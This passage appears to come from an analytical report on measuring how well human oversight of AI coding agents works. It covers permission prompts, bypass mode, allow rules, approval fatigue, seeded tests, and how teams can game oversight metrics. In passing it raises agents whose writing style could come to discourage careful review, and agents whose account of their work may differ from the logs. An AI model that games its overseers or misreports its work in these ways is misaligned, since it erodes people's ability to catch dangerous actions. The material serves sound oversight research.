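A dangerous action can get past a permission prompt in three ways: the agent is in bypass mode, an allow rule exempts the action, or the user approves it. Effective coverage combines all three into the share of dangerous actions that the prompts actually stop:

effective coverage = (1 − *b*) × (1 − *r*) × *d*

Here *b* is the share of dangerous actions that happen in bypass mode, *r* is the share of the remaining dangerous actions that allow rules exempt from prompting, and *d* is the share of the prompted dangerous actions that people stop. Each share applies only to the actions left over from the step before, so the formula doesn't require the three to be independent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent has already done something irreversible, the prompt only notifies the user. Such an action can't count as stopped, whatever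 the user answers.

Suppose Hanne's employer measures its 60 developers for a year. In the first quarter, *b* is 10%, *r* is 20% and *d* is 17%. By the fourth quarter, *b* is 25%, *r* is 45% and *d* is 5%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 dangerous actions at each step, although a real team would probably have far fewer.

| | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
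| Outside bypass mode | 900 | 750 |
| Not exempted by a rule | 720 | 413 |
| Stopped by a person | 122 | 21 |
| Effective coverage | 12.2% | 2.1% |

Coverage fell by 83%. The employer would want to know how much of that came from each cause, but with simple subtraction, the answer depends on the order in which the causes are counted. If the change in detection rate is counted first, it lowers coverage from 12.2% to 3.6%, which is 85% of the decline. If bypass mode and allow rules are counted first, they lower coverage to 7.0%, and the lower detection rate then accounts for only 49% of the decline.

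Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn a product into a sum, and the order of its terms doesn't matter. For each factor, the analyst divides the fourth-quarter value by the first-quarter value and takes the natural logarithm of the result.

| Factor | First quarter | Fourth quarter | Logarithm of the ratio | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside bypass mode (1 − *b*) | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.18 | 10% |
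| Not exempted (1 − *r*) | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.37 | 21% |
| Stopped by a person (*d*) | 0.17 | 0.05 | −1.22 | 69% |
| Effective coverage | 0.122 | 0.021 | −1.78 | 100% |

Less attentive review therefore accounts for about 69% of the fall, broad rules for 21% and bypass mode for 10%. An employer that monitored only its settings would have missed the largest cause. The method stops working if any factor reaches zero, because zero has no logarithm. If nobody stops a single test item in a quarter, the employer should report that instead.

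These shares explain the decline, but they aren't enough to decide what to fix. If Hanne's employer removed every bypass and every broad rule in the fourth quarter but attention stayed the same, coverage would rise only to 5%. If everyone read every prompt perfectly but the settings stayed the same, it would rise to 41%. The employer would have to improve both the settings and attention to get much above 41%.

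Effective coverage measures only the permission prompts. A sandbox might still contain the effects of an action that the user approved, and a backup might reverse them. Coverage of 2.1% therefore doesn't mean that 97.9% of dangerous actions cause harm.

### How precise the result is

The bypass rate and the exempted share can come from complete logs, so they have little sampling error. The detection rate comes from tests, and these 60 developers can provide only roughly 200 independent items in a quarter. With 200 items, the earlier sample-size formula gives a detection rate of 17% a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 22%.

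That uncertainty also affects coverage. In the first quarter, 72% of dangerous actions reached a person, so the range for coverage is about 8.5% to 16%. In the fourth quarter, developers stopped 10 of 200 items. The simple formula is less reliable for such low rates, but the Wilson interval, which works better here, gives a range of about 2.7% to 9% for detection and 1.1% to 3.7% for coverage. The coverage ranges for the two quarters are far apart, so Hanne's employer can be confident that coverage fell.

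The causes of the fall are less certain. Attention accounts for 53% of it if the true detection rate in the fourth quarter was 9%, and 77% if the true rate was 2.7%. Smaller changes are also hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 tests per quarter, the margin of error for the difference between two quarters is about 7 points, so a fall in detection from 17% to 14% could easily be due to chance.

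### Why published figures don't fit the formula

Anthropic's published figures for bypass mode (25%), allow rules (49.5%) and detection (13.6%) can't be used in the formula to estimate coverage for Claude Code. Multiplying 0.75, 0.505 and 0.136 gives 5.2%, but the formula needs shares of dangerous actions, and the bypass figure is a share of sessions while the allow-rule figure is a share of users. The detection figure comes from paid testers, who weren't working on their own projects.

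The difference can be large. Suppose 25 of every 100 sessions run in bypass mode and have 300 actions each, while the other 75 have 100 actions each. Half of all actions then happen in bypass mode. If those actions are also twice as likely to be dangerous, because people let the agent deploy software overnight, *b* is 67%. If they are half as likely to be dangerous, because people use bypass mode for unimportant projects, *b* is 33%.

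The same problem affects *r*. A user with a Python rule might rarely run Python, or run it for everything. Even the share of all actions that are exempted can mislead, since those actions may be mostly harmless tests.

To estimate the shares in the formula, Hanne's employer could draw a random sample of actions from each mode and have reviewers grade how much harm each could have done. If truly dangerous actions are too rare to appear in the sample, reviewers could use a wider category, such as any action that deletes data, sends it outside the company or changes a live system. The employer should then label the result as coverage of high-risk actions.

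### Cohort tables

A company-wide average can hide a change if many people join. A cohort table groups users by when they started and follows each group over time. The example below shows the bypass rate in a growing firm where every developer runs the same number of actions.

| Started in | Developers | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 10 | 6% | 12% | 18% | 24% |
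| Quarter 2 | 10 | – | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Quarter 3 | 20 | – | – | 6% | 12% |
| Quarter 4 | 40 | – | – | – | 6% |
| Everyone | 80 | 6% | 9% | 10.5% | 11.3% |

The overall rate has nearly levelled off, but only because the firm keeps hiring people who haven't yet picked up the habit. Each group's rate still rises by six points every quarter. If hiring stopped and the pattern continued, the overall rate would jump to 17.3% next quarter.

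Each new group starts at 6%, so newcomers in the fourth quarter behave like those in the first. If a product update had made prompts more annoying in the third quarter, the rate would probably have risen in all the groups at once. In a group of ten, however, one developer who runs everything in bypass mode adds ten percentage points to the rate, so the analyst should check for that before drawing conclusions.

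Developers who leave the company can also distort the table. If the most cautious people leave, the rate for their group rises even though nobody changes their behaviour. The table should show how many developers remain in each group.

### When a change should trigger an alert

Some variation is due to chance, so the employer needs to decide in advance what size of change it will investigate. Manufacturers often use a control chart, which sets a limit three standard errors from the normal level. For 200 tests and a normal detection rate of 17%, one standard error is about 2.7 points, so the lower limit is about 9%. A result of 5% would trigger an alert, but 12% would not.

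A limit of two standard errors, about 12%, would catch smaller declines but cause many more false alarms, which may well lead people to ignore alerts about approval fatigue. An employer checking seven unrelated measures every month would have an 86% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 11% for a limit of three standard errors.

Control charts can miss a slow decline. If detection fell by one point each quarter, it would take about two years to reach the 9% limit, and no single quarter would look alarming. The employer should therefore compare each quarter's result with the first quarter's as well as the previous quarter's. It should also set minimum coverage for its most important systems, such as the database that holds patients' results.

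In a clinical example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests a simple schedule of weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents, system updates or sudden changes in performance. Senior clinicians and safety staff then judge whether a change is random variation or drift.

An alert needs a planned response. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several for a system whose performance has declined, including limiting where the agent may work, adding a fixed automatic check and increasing human review. More human review would be a poor choice when the detection rate has fallen because people are already overwhelmed by prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approval if its auto mode classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A person can then intervene, but the prompts may reach someone who is no longer used to reading them.

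Measures can also change because the software does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that fixed rules for judging an agent's work become unreliable when policies or the format of logged events change. Until version 2.1.216, for example, Claude Code recorded some technical failures of the prompt as rejections by the user, and later versions record them as automatic decisions. An employer that upgraded could see its rejection rate fall even though users rejected as many prompts as before. The employer should record the version with every event, mark each relevant update on its charts and, where possible, run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks.

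### One index or a panel

A single index such as effective coverage is easy to report to a board and shows how several modest changes combine. It can also reveal when one form of circumvention replaces another. Suppose managers tell Hanne's team to use bypass mode less, and *b* falls from 25% to 10%. If developers respond by writing broader allow rules, and *r* rises from 45% to 54%, almost the same share of dangerous actions reaches a person as before, even though the bypass rate alone would suggest an improvement.

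But an index can rise while one of its parts gets worse. Suppose half of the team's dangerous actions now happen in auto mode, a quarter in bypass mode and a quarter in manual mode. Auto mode's classifier stops 89% of the dangerous actions it reviews, but it doesn't review all of them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* found that, on a deliberately ambiguous set of tasks, an earlier version missed many more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported, largely because it didn't check file edits. If the classifier reviews 80% of the dangerous actions in auto mode, it stops 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.89, or 35.6% of the total. People in manual mode, with *r* still at 45% and *d* at 5%, stop only another 0.7%.

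Coverage has improved from 2.1% to 36.3%, but people in manual mode still stop only one in 20 of the dangerous actions they see. These actions may be the most important ones, because Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. A board that saw only the index might conclude that the attention problem had gone away.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* supports using several measures, arguing that an evaluation of human oversight should cover detection, the quality of people's interventions, the time and mental effort involved, and how well the system recovers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of a difference that a single measure can miss. Two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone, but to reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and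 the other 29.6%.

The best choice is to report all seven measures together, with effective coverage next to the three figures used to calculate it. The workaround rate and the false positive rate should stay out of the index, because they concern refused requests and blocked actions, and no obvious formula converts them into a share of dangerous actions stopped. Adding them with arbitrary weights would make the result impossible to interpret.

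### Signs that oversight is weakening

Seeded tests take time to produce a result, so earlier signs would be useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes several in addition to the requests for more information described earlier.

The first two measures use ordinary logs. If people spend less time on each review but approve just as often, or if their review time doesn't grow as the agent's work becomes more complex, they may have stopped paying attention. The same may be true if they disagree with the agent less often. The optional tracing feature in Claude Code records how long each action waits for a person's decision, although that includes any time the person spends away from the screen.

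The paper also recommends planting known errors in an agent's output, which is the same as the seeded test, and says an employer can use missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Of the proposed signs, only missed errors are among the seven measures.

Another proposal is to check whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. Tired users approve fluent summaries more readily, so if developers train agents on users' approvals, they could reward a style that discourages careful reading. The paper introduces this analysis as a new idea and reports no test of it. Finally, reviewers can re-examine a sample of past decisions and compare the agent's account of its work with the log of what it did.

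These signs are easy to collect once logging is in place, but the paper doesn't give thresholds for them. An employer could use them to decide when to run extra seeded tests. For example, if the median review time fell by half in a month, the employer could run the next round of tests early.

### Is this surveillance of staff?

The objection is serious, and the people who propose such monitoring accept much of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these methods workplace surveillance and warns that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. It also cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. If Hanne's bonus depended on her review time, she could leave each prompt open for ten seconds while she read her email.

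The data can be very personal. When a developer signs in with a Claude account, Claude Code's records include their email address and link each command and permission decision to them. To calculate the exempted share, the employer may also have to log the text of commands, which can contain passwords or customer data. A better design would compare each command with the developer's rules locally and send only the result, such as "exempted by a grade 4 rule".

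The employer can answer part of the objection by reporting results only for groups of at least ten people, so managers never see Hanne's own figures. Changes in a group's results can still identify someone. If a team of 11 has three people with broad rules, and only two in the month after one person leaves, colleagues can guess that the person who left had broad rules. Publishing quarterly instead of monthly and combining small teams make such guesses harder.

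Cohort tables and the time to first bypass can't be completely anonymous, because they depend on recognising the same person from one quarter to the next. The employer can replace names with random codes and give the key to someone outside the developers' line of management, such as a data protection officer.

The other main safeguard is to limit how long the employer keeps the data. Once it has calculated a quarter's results, it needs only the totals and, for each code, the dates of first use and first bypass. It could delete the detailed records after 90 days. Security staff may need to keep some records longer to investigate incidents, but they should store these separately and not use them to rate developers.

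These protections are strong enough to justify counting bypass sessions and allow rules, which are settings on the employer's own machines. The case for timing individual reviews or analysing signs of fatigue is weaker, because such data is more intrusive and harder to interpret, and seeded tests measure attention more directly. An employer should collect this data only if staff have agreed and the employer has shown that it predicts detection. Developers who feel watched may also move their work to personal accounts, where the employer can't measure it.

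### What the law requires

The bypass rate, detection rate and other figures proposed here could help organisations meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, though the Act does not require any of these figures. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on automation, and override or stop the system. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how these systems perform after sale. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to competent people, monitor how the systems operate, and keep their automatic logs for at least six months, which would rule out deleting those logs after 90 days.

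None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products.

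An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, even when Hanne uses it to write software for hospitals, but the monitoring might. The Act's employment category includes AI systems that evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so an AI tool that scored each developer's attention could become a high-risk system in December 2027. The employer would then have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it. Counting bypass sessions for a whole team, without using AI, would not raise this problem.

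US state laws on frontier AI apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, not to employers like Hanne's. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes the part of this duty that covers "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". That refers to a model evading its overseers, not to staff who switch off prompts. The law also doesn't require the description to include a rate.

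New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could ask for bypass and detection rates as evidence that a developer's safeguards work in practice, but reporting these rates is not one of the main duties in either law. For now, companies that publish them do so voluntarily, as Anthropic did in August.

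## Telling erosion from earned trust

Suppose that over a year Hanne's colleagues approve a growing share of their agent's requests and use bypass mode more often. They may have stopped paying attention, the agent may have become reliable enough to need less checking, the team may be giving it safer tasks, or the vendor may have changed what triggers a prompt. Any of these would raise both rates. Two long-run studies, one of permission settings and one of code review, found trends of this kind, and neither fully separates the explanations.

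### Anthropic's study of experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code sessions by how many sessions the user had already run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval (full auto-approval) in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, so one session can contain many turns.

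Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Data from Anthropic's own staff fit this account. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A model judged which sessions succeeded, but these figures are still better evidence of earned trust than the interruptions are, because they cover results as well as autonomy.

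The interruptions are weak evidence that users were watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Some corrections may have stopped something harmful, but none of the listed reasons is specifically about safety.

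The rise in interruptions could also come entirely from more sessions running on auto-approval. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. With 20% of sessions on auto-approval, the overall rate is 5%. With 40%, it is 9%. These rates match Anthropic's figures, although nobody in the example watches either kind of session more closely than before. Anthropic's account allows for this, since it describes a switch from one method of oversight to another. The study doesn't measure whether watching catches as many dangerous actions as approving actions one by one did.

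Turns also differ in how many actions they contain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a novice's prompt typically sets off about five actions and an expert's about 12. If the turns of new and experienced users differed by the same amount, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though the rate per turn nearly doubled. This comparison is only illustrative, because the report rated people's knowledge of the task, not how long they had used the product.

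Another problem is that people who reach 750 sessions may have preferred auto-approval from the start. The study's figures on experience cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so someone with 750 sessions by then had averaged nearly five a day. Suppose nine in ten new users auto-approve 18% of their sessions and soon leave, while the tenth auto-approves 40% and stays. The average would rise from about 20% among new users to 40% among those who reach 750 sessions, even though nobody had changed their behavior. A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) makes this more plausible, because the autonomy people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities.

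A change in the mix of tasks probably explains less. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Even if nobody used auto-approval while fixing code, and its use in other work stayed the same, that shift would raise a 20% auto-approval rate only to about 24%. Changes within the other kinds of work could add to this. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

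Evidence about the effect of new models is mixed. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. It argues that better models can't be the only cause, because the increase was smooth and didn't jump with each release. But Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from the company's customers, shows the longest turns rising above 150 minutes soon after people adopted Claude Opus 4.7 and then settling near 90. If a team's habits change in the week of a release, the new model is probably part of the reason.

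### Reviewers of AI-written code

The second study, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), follows the same people over time, which avoids the problem of who stays. It uses a public dataset of GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone can review before they become part of the project. The researchers selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in the first seven months of 2025, a total of 11,429 reviews. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts, called deciles.

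| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews gave comments without a verdict. Among reviews with a verdict, approval rose from 71% to 88%.

The change was smaller when the researchers compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half (30.1% against 36.8%). Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a third, found nearly the same decile figures using only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. It describes the overall shift as small.

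### What the controls rule out

Reviewers gain experience over time, so a rise in approval could come from their experience or from something else that changed over the same period. For each of 343 reviewers, Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted approval from the date and the number of earlier reviews. Experience predicted approval, while the date added almost nothing. This is evidence against the rise coming from a change that affected everyone in the same month, such as a new version of an agent. But for any one reviewer, experience and date always rise together. The model can separate their effects only because people review in bursts, and a median of 17 reviews per person is little data for doing so.

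Shorter pull requests don't explain the trend either, because the median number of changed lines stayed about the same. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, since a ten-line change to a login system can be harder to judge than 300 lines of documentation.

The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. Approval of human-written work fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The rise was therefore specific to AI-written code, rather than a sign that reviewers had become more lenient in general.

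That still leaves several possibilities. The agents may have improved when human programmers didn't, or developers may have started giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the hard ones. Suppose reviewers always approve 50% of easy changes and 20% of hard ones. The shares of easy work assumed in this table then produce overall approval rates close to the study's results, even though no reviewer's standards change.

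| | Assumed share of easy changes | Approval in the example | Approval in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, January | 60% | 38% | 37.8% |
| Human-written, June | 30% | 29% | 29.1% |
| AI-written, January | 35% | 30.5% | 30.7% |
| AI-written, July | 70% | 41% | 41.7% |

Nobody knows whether the mix of work shifted this much. To find out, the researchers would need to grade the difficulty of a sample of changes from each month.

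### Fewer comments and longer delays

The researchers suspect habituation, in which people reduce their effort after many good experiences, mainly because comments fell by 22%. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. Reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

But a comment usually records a problem, and even a careful reviewer finds fewer problems in better code. Approvals probably also have fewer comments than other reviews. If they had none, the rise in approvals alone would lower the average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, which is nearly the whole fall. If they averaged half a comment, the rise would account for about half of the fall. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also reports that the comments reviewers did write stayed as long, as varied and as technically specific as before.

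The median delay before a review increased from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This delay includes the time before the reviewer opens the change, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers read more carefully. A change that waits overnight and gets a ten-second glance has a long delay. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had longer queues and spent less time on each change, which is plausible, but the data don't include reading time.

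Eye-tracking measures effort more directly. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, although they didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Few employers could use eye-tracking routinely, but review software can record which files a reviewer opened and whether they ran the code before approving it.

We also can't infer a trend in responses to permission prompts from one in code review. Hanne could read every line of code the agent writes but approve its commands without reading them. Among the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

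### Whether the code got better

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality over time. If the agents' code improved enough, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Other researchers have studied defects in the code from the same dataset, and their results include support for both erosion and earned trust.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) measured how often a later pull request corrected a mistake in one already merged into a project. Within 30 days, this happened to 3.68% of AI-written changes and 2.34% of human-written ones. In projects with both kinds, the odds were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes. This suggests that reviewers had reason to treat AI-written code more cautiously than human-written code, but a single comparison doesn't show whether the gap was shrinking.

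Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured how often developers reversed a change within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for human-written changes, 6.1% for changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for changes by Devin, an agent from the company Cognition. A reviewer who began checking both agents' changes less closely may therefore have been right to do so for Codex but not for Devin. The rates may also differ because people give the two agents different work.

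The best evidence for earned trust is in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* by Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026). They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and traced later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. The share of AI-written changes that introduced a bug fell between the second and third parts, and was never significantly higher than for human-written changes. Some of the fall could be because people have had less time to find bugs in later changes, but that would affect the final part most, and the share barely changed there.

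None of these studies links defects to individual reviewers' experience. Researchers would need at least to compare the defects in the changes each person approved early on with those in the changes they approved later. That comparison alone would not settle the question, as a hypothetical example shows. In each row of the example, the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good changes.

| | Changes with a defect | Defects the reviewer catches | Approval rate | Defects among approved changes |
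|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| Better agent | 5% | 60% | 88% | 2.3% |
| Less attentive reviewer | 20% | 22% | 88% | 17.8% |
| Both | 8% | 40% | 88% | 5.5% |

Approval rises to 88% in all three later rows. The defect rate distinguishes the better agent from the less attentive reviewer, but in the last row it nearly halves even though the reviewer has become worse at catching defects. An employer that checked only the defect rate wouldn't notice the problem until the agent was given work it couldn't do well.

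### A decision procedure

Seeded tests fill that gap, because the tester decides how many dangerous items to plant. An employer that sees a rising approval or bypass rate can work through six comparisons:

1. **The measure with itself.** Check that the product, the settings and the definition of the rate stayed the same. If they didn't, start a new series.
2. **Similar work and the same people.** Recalculate the rate for each type of task, using only people who were present throughout. If the rise disappears, the mix of tasks or people caused it.
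3. **Experience with calendar time.** Use a cohort table. If newcomers start at a higher rate than earlier newcomers did, look for a change in the agent or the product. If the rate rises only with experience, the change is in people's habits.
4. **AI work with human work.** If approval rises for both, deadlines or a general change in standards may be responsible. If it rises only for AI work, the cause could be trust or habituation.
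5. **Effort with approvals.** See whether people have relaxed everywhere or only where mistakes are cheap. Trust that people have adjusted to the risk should leave their effort on dangerous work unchanged.
6. **Detection with defects.** Compare results from seeded tests with the harm or defects that actually got through.

An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* illustrates the fifth comparison. He runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once and checks on them when needed, but he seems to adjust his trust to the work, because he goes back to approving the agent's steps when it affects other teams. A log counting only his auto mode sessions would make him look careless, but it would also miss any danger in the sessions he wasn't watching.

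The last comparison has four main outcomes.

| Detection in seeded tests | Defects or harm that got through | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falling | Earned trust |
| Falling | Rising | Erosion |
| Falling | Steady or falling | A better agent is hiding weaker review |
| Steady | Rising | The agent got worse, the work got riskier, or more of it skips review |

The third outcome is the hardest to judge, because a sensible reviewer should object less often as real dangers become rarer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, it is:

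β = (harmless items ÷ dangerous items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The reviewer should object when what they see is at least β times as likely for a dangerous item as for a harmless one. Suppose a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, and the reviewer's ability to tell the two kinds apart, d′, is 2. If one item in 50 is dangerous, β is about 1 and the reviewer catches 84% of dangerous items. If the agent improves until only one in 500 is dangerous, β rises to about 10, and a reviewer using the best threshold catches only 44%. The reviewer's ability is unchanged, and they are responding correctly to a safer agent.

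So a lower detection rate isn't always erosion. If d′ has also fallen, people have become worse at telling dangerous items from harmless ones, and better agents don't justify that. If d′ is steady, the employer has to decide whether the new threshold suits the stakes. In the example, if a miss were 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the best detection rate would return to 84%. Hanne can reasonably relax about commands that rebuild a test page, but not about those that touch patients' results. A change in threshold may not show up in accuracy alone. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants using different designs of an AI adviser were about equally accurate, but those who received direct recommendations needed less evidence before they acted.

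Counting every later fix to the same file as a defect can overstate defects about fivefold. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9% of AI-written changes had a later fix that touched the same file, but when they checked what each fix did, only 4.5% had one that corrected the original change. Quarterly defect counts are also small enough to vary a lot by chance. If Hanne's employer merges 500 AI-written changes a quarter and 4.5% need correcting, it should expect about 23 defects, but the count could fall anywhere from about 13 to 32.

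### Breaks in a series

Many analyses of Claude Code in August 2026 would have stopped at the first comparison. From August 14, new sessions on several plans started in auto mode. People who had pinned a different default kept it, and Anthropic offered some others a choice. Enterprise customers stayed on the old default at first, and most other Claude apps switched in late October, so there was no single date on which everyone changed.

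Approval rates from before and after the switch cover different prompts. Suppose a team rejects 30 of 1,000 prompts, an approval rate of 97%. A classifier then handles 900 routine actions, including five that people would have rejected. The team now sees 100 prompts and rejects 25, so its approval rate drops to 75%, even though people answer each prompt just as they would have before. The remaining prompts can be a highly selected group. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode are interrupted even once.

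The rates also describe different people. If Anthropic repeated its February study now and counted every session without manual approval, the share among new users could rise from 20% to nearly 100% without any of them choosing to skip manual approval. That count would also combine auto mode, which replaces manual approval with another safeguard, and full auto-approval, which removes it without a replacement.

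Data from people who pinned manual mode before August continues through the break, but it only represents people like them. A staggered launch can provide more information. Suppose the use of bypass mode fell by eight percentage points among customers whose plans had switched to the new default and by three points among those whose plans hadn't switched yet. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the new default caused about five points of the fall. An employer can create this comparison by switching half of its teams, chosen at random, a month before the rest.

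### Better figures without better protection

A team can also break a series on purpose. Suppose Hanne's employer wants its bypass rate below 10%. In one quarter, its agents take 10,000 actions that would face a check in manual mode, and 2,500 of those actions run in bypass mode outside a sealed environment. The managers then make three changes, one after another.

| Change | Actions counted as bypass | Out of | Published rate | Actions that nobody and nothing checked |
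|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |
| Count containers with limited internet access as sealed | 1,900 | 10,000 | 19% | 2,500 |
| Replace bypass mode on some machines with a rule that allows every command | 900 | 10,000 | 9% | 2,500 |
| Add file reads, which never need approval, to the total | 900 | 15,000 | 6% | 2,500 |

The managers can defend each change, and the published rate falls by three quarters even though just as many of the original actions run unchecked as before. Companies have plenty of room for such choices. Anthropic's figures for June 2026 range from 5% to 62%, depending on which settings count and whether the rate is a share of users or of sessions. A company could truthfully report any of these as its headline measure.

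The best protection is to recalculate earlier periods whenever a definition changes. With the new definition of a sealed container and the larger total, the first rate would have been 1,900 out of 15,000, or 12.7%, so about half of the starting 25% had nothing to do with behaviour. But recalculating wouldn't reveal the switch from bypass mode to a broad rule, because the developers did stop using that mode. The exempted share, effective coverage and the raw number of unchecked actions would all show the switch.

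Teams can also manipulate the other measures. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found bug fixes by searching for words such as "fix" and "crash" in developers' descriptions of their changes, and Kraishan found reversals in a similar way. A team that knew about such a search could lower its measured defect rate by writing "update" instead. Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when one reviewer approves a long run of changes in a row, but a reviewer could avoid that inspection by occasionally rejecting something trivial.

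Someone outside the team should hold the definitions and approve any change to them. Each quarter, that person should also check a random sample of raw session records, including some the team has classified as sealed or exempt, and count how many of the actions had a working safeguard.

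## Removing the reasons to bypass and checking that it worked

Hanne switched off her coding agent's prompts so it could work overnight, and she took her toxicology request to another chatbot because a classifier had blocked it. Training her to be more careful would fix neither problem. Other remedies change the safeguard or the way people work with it, and each should improve a different measure.

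| Remedy | Reason for bypassing that it reduces | What should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Constant interruptions | Detection rate |
| Automated review | Waiting for a person | Bypass rate |
| Rules that users write in advance | Answering the same question repeatedly | Prompts per day, with no fall in detection |
| Reversible actions | Having to judge a command before it runs | Lasting harm per session |
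| Verified access | Refusals of legitimate professional work | Workaround rate after refusal |

### Asking less often

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them hard to judge. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen score ran automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, each further review lowered the detection rate by two percentage points, until it reached 20%.

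| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's detection rate falls to 20% at the 65th review. If all 125 actions need review, the reviewer therefore checks almost half of them while approving four in five dangerous actions.

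Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the advantage of reviewing less follows from that assumption. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later on. If cutting prompts kept detection at 17%, people would stop more dangerous actions than the 5% they catch late in a session, as long as the remaining prompts covered at least 30% of those actions, because 30% of 17% is about 5%. Even if the remaining prompts covered every dangerous action, people would still miss about 83%.

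It can also be hard to agree on which prompts to remove. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. An employer could ask several of its developers to grade the most common prompts, and remove only the prompts that nearly all the developers consider safe.

### Letting a classifier review actions

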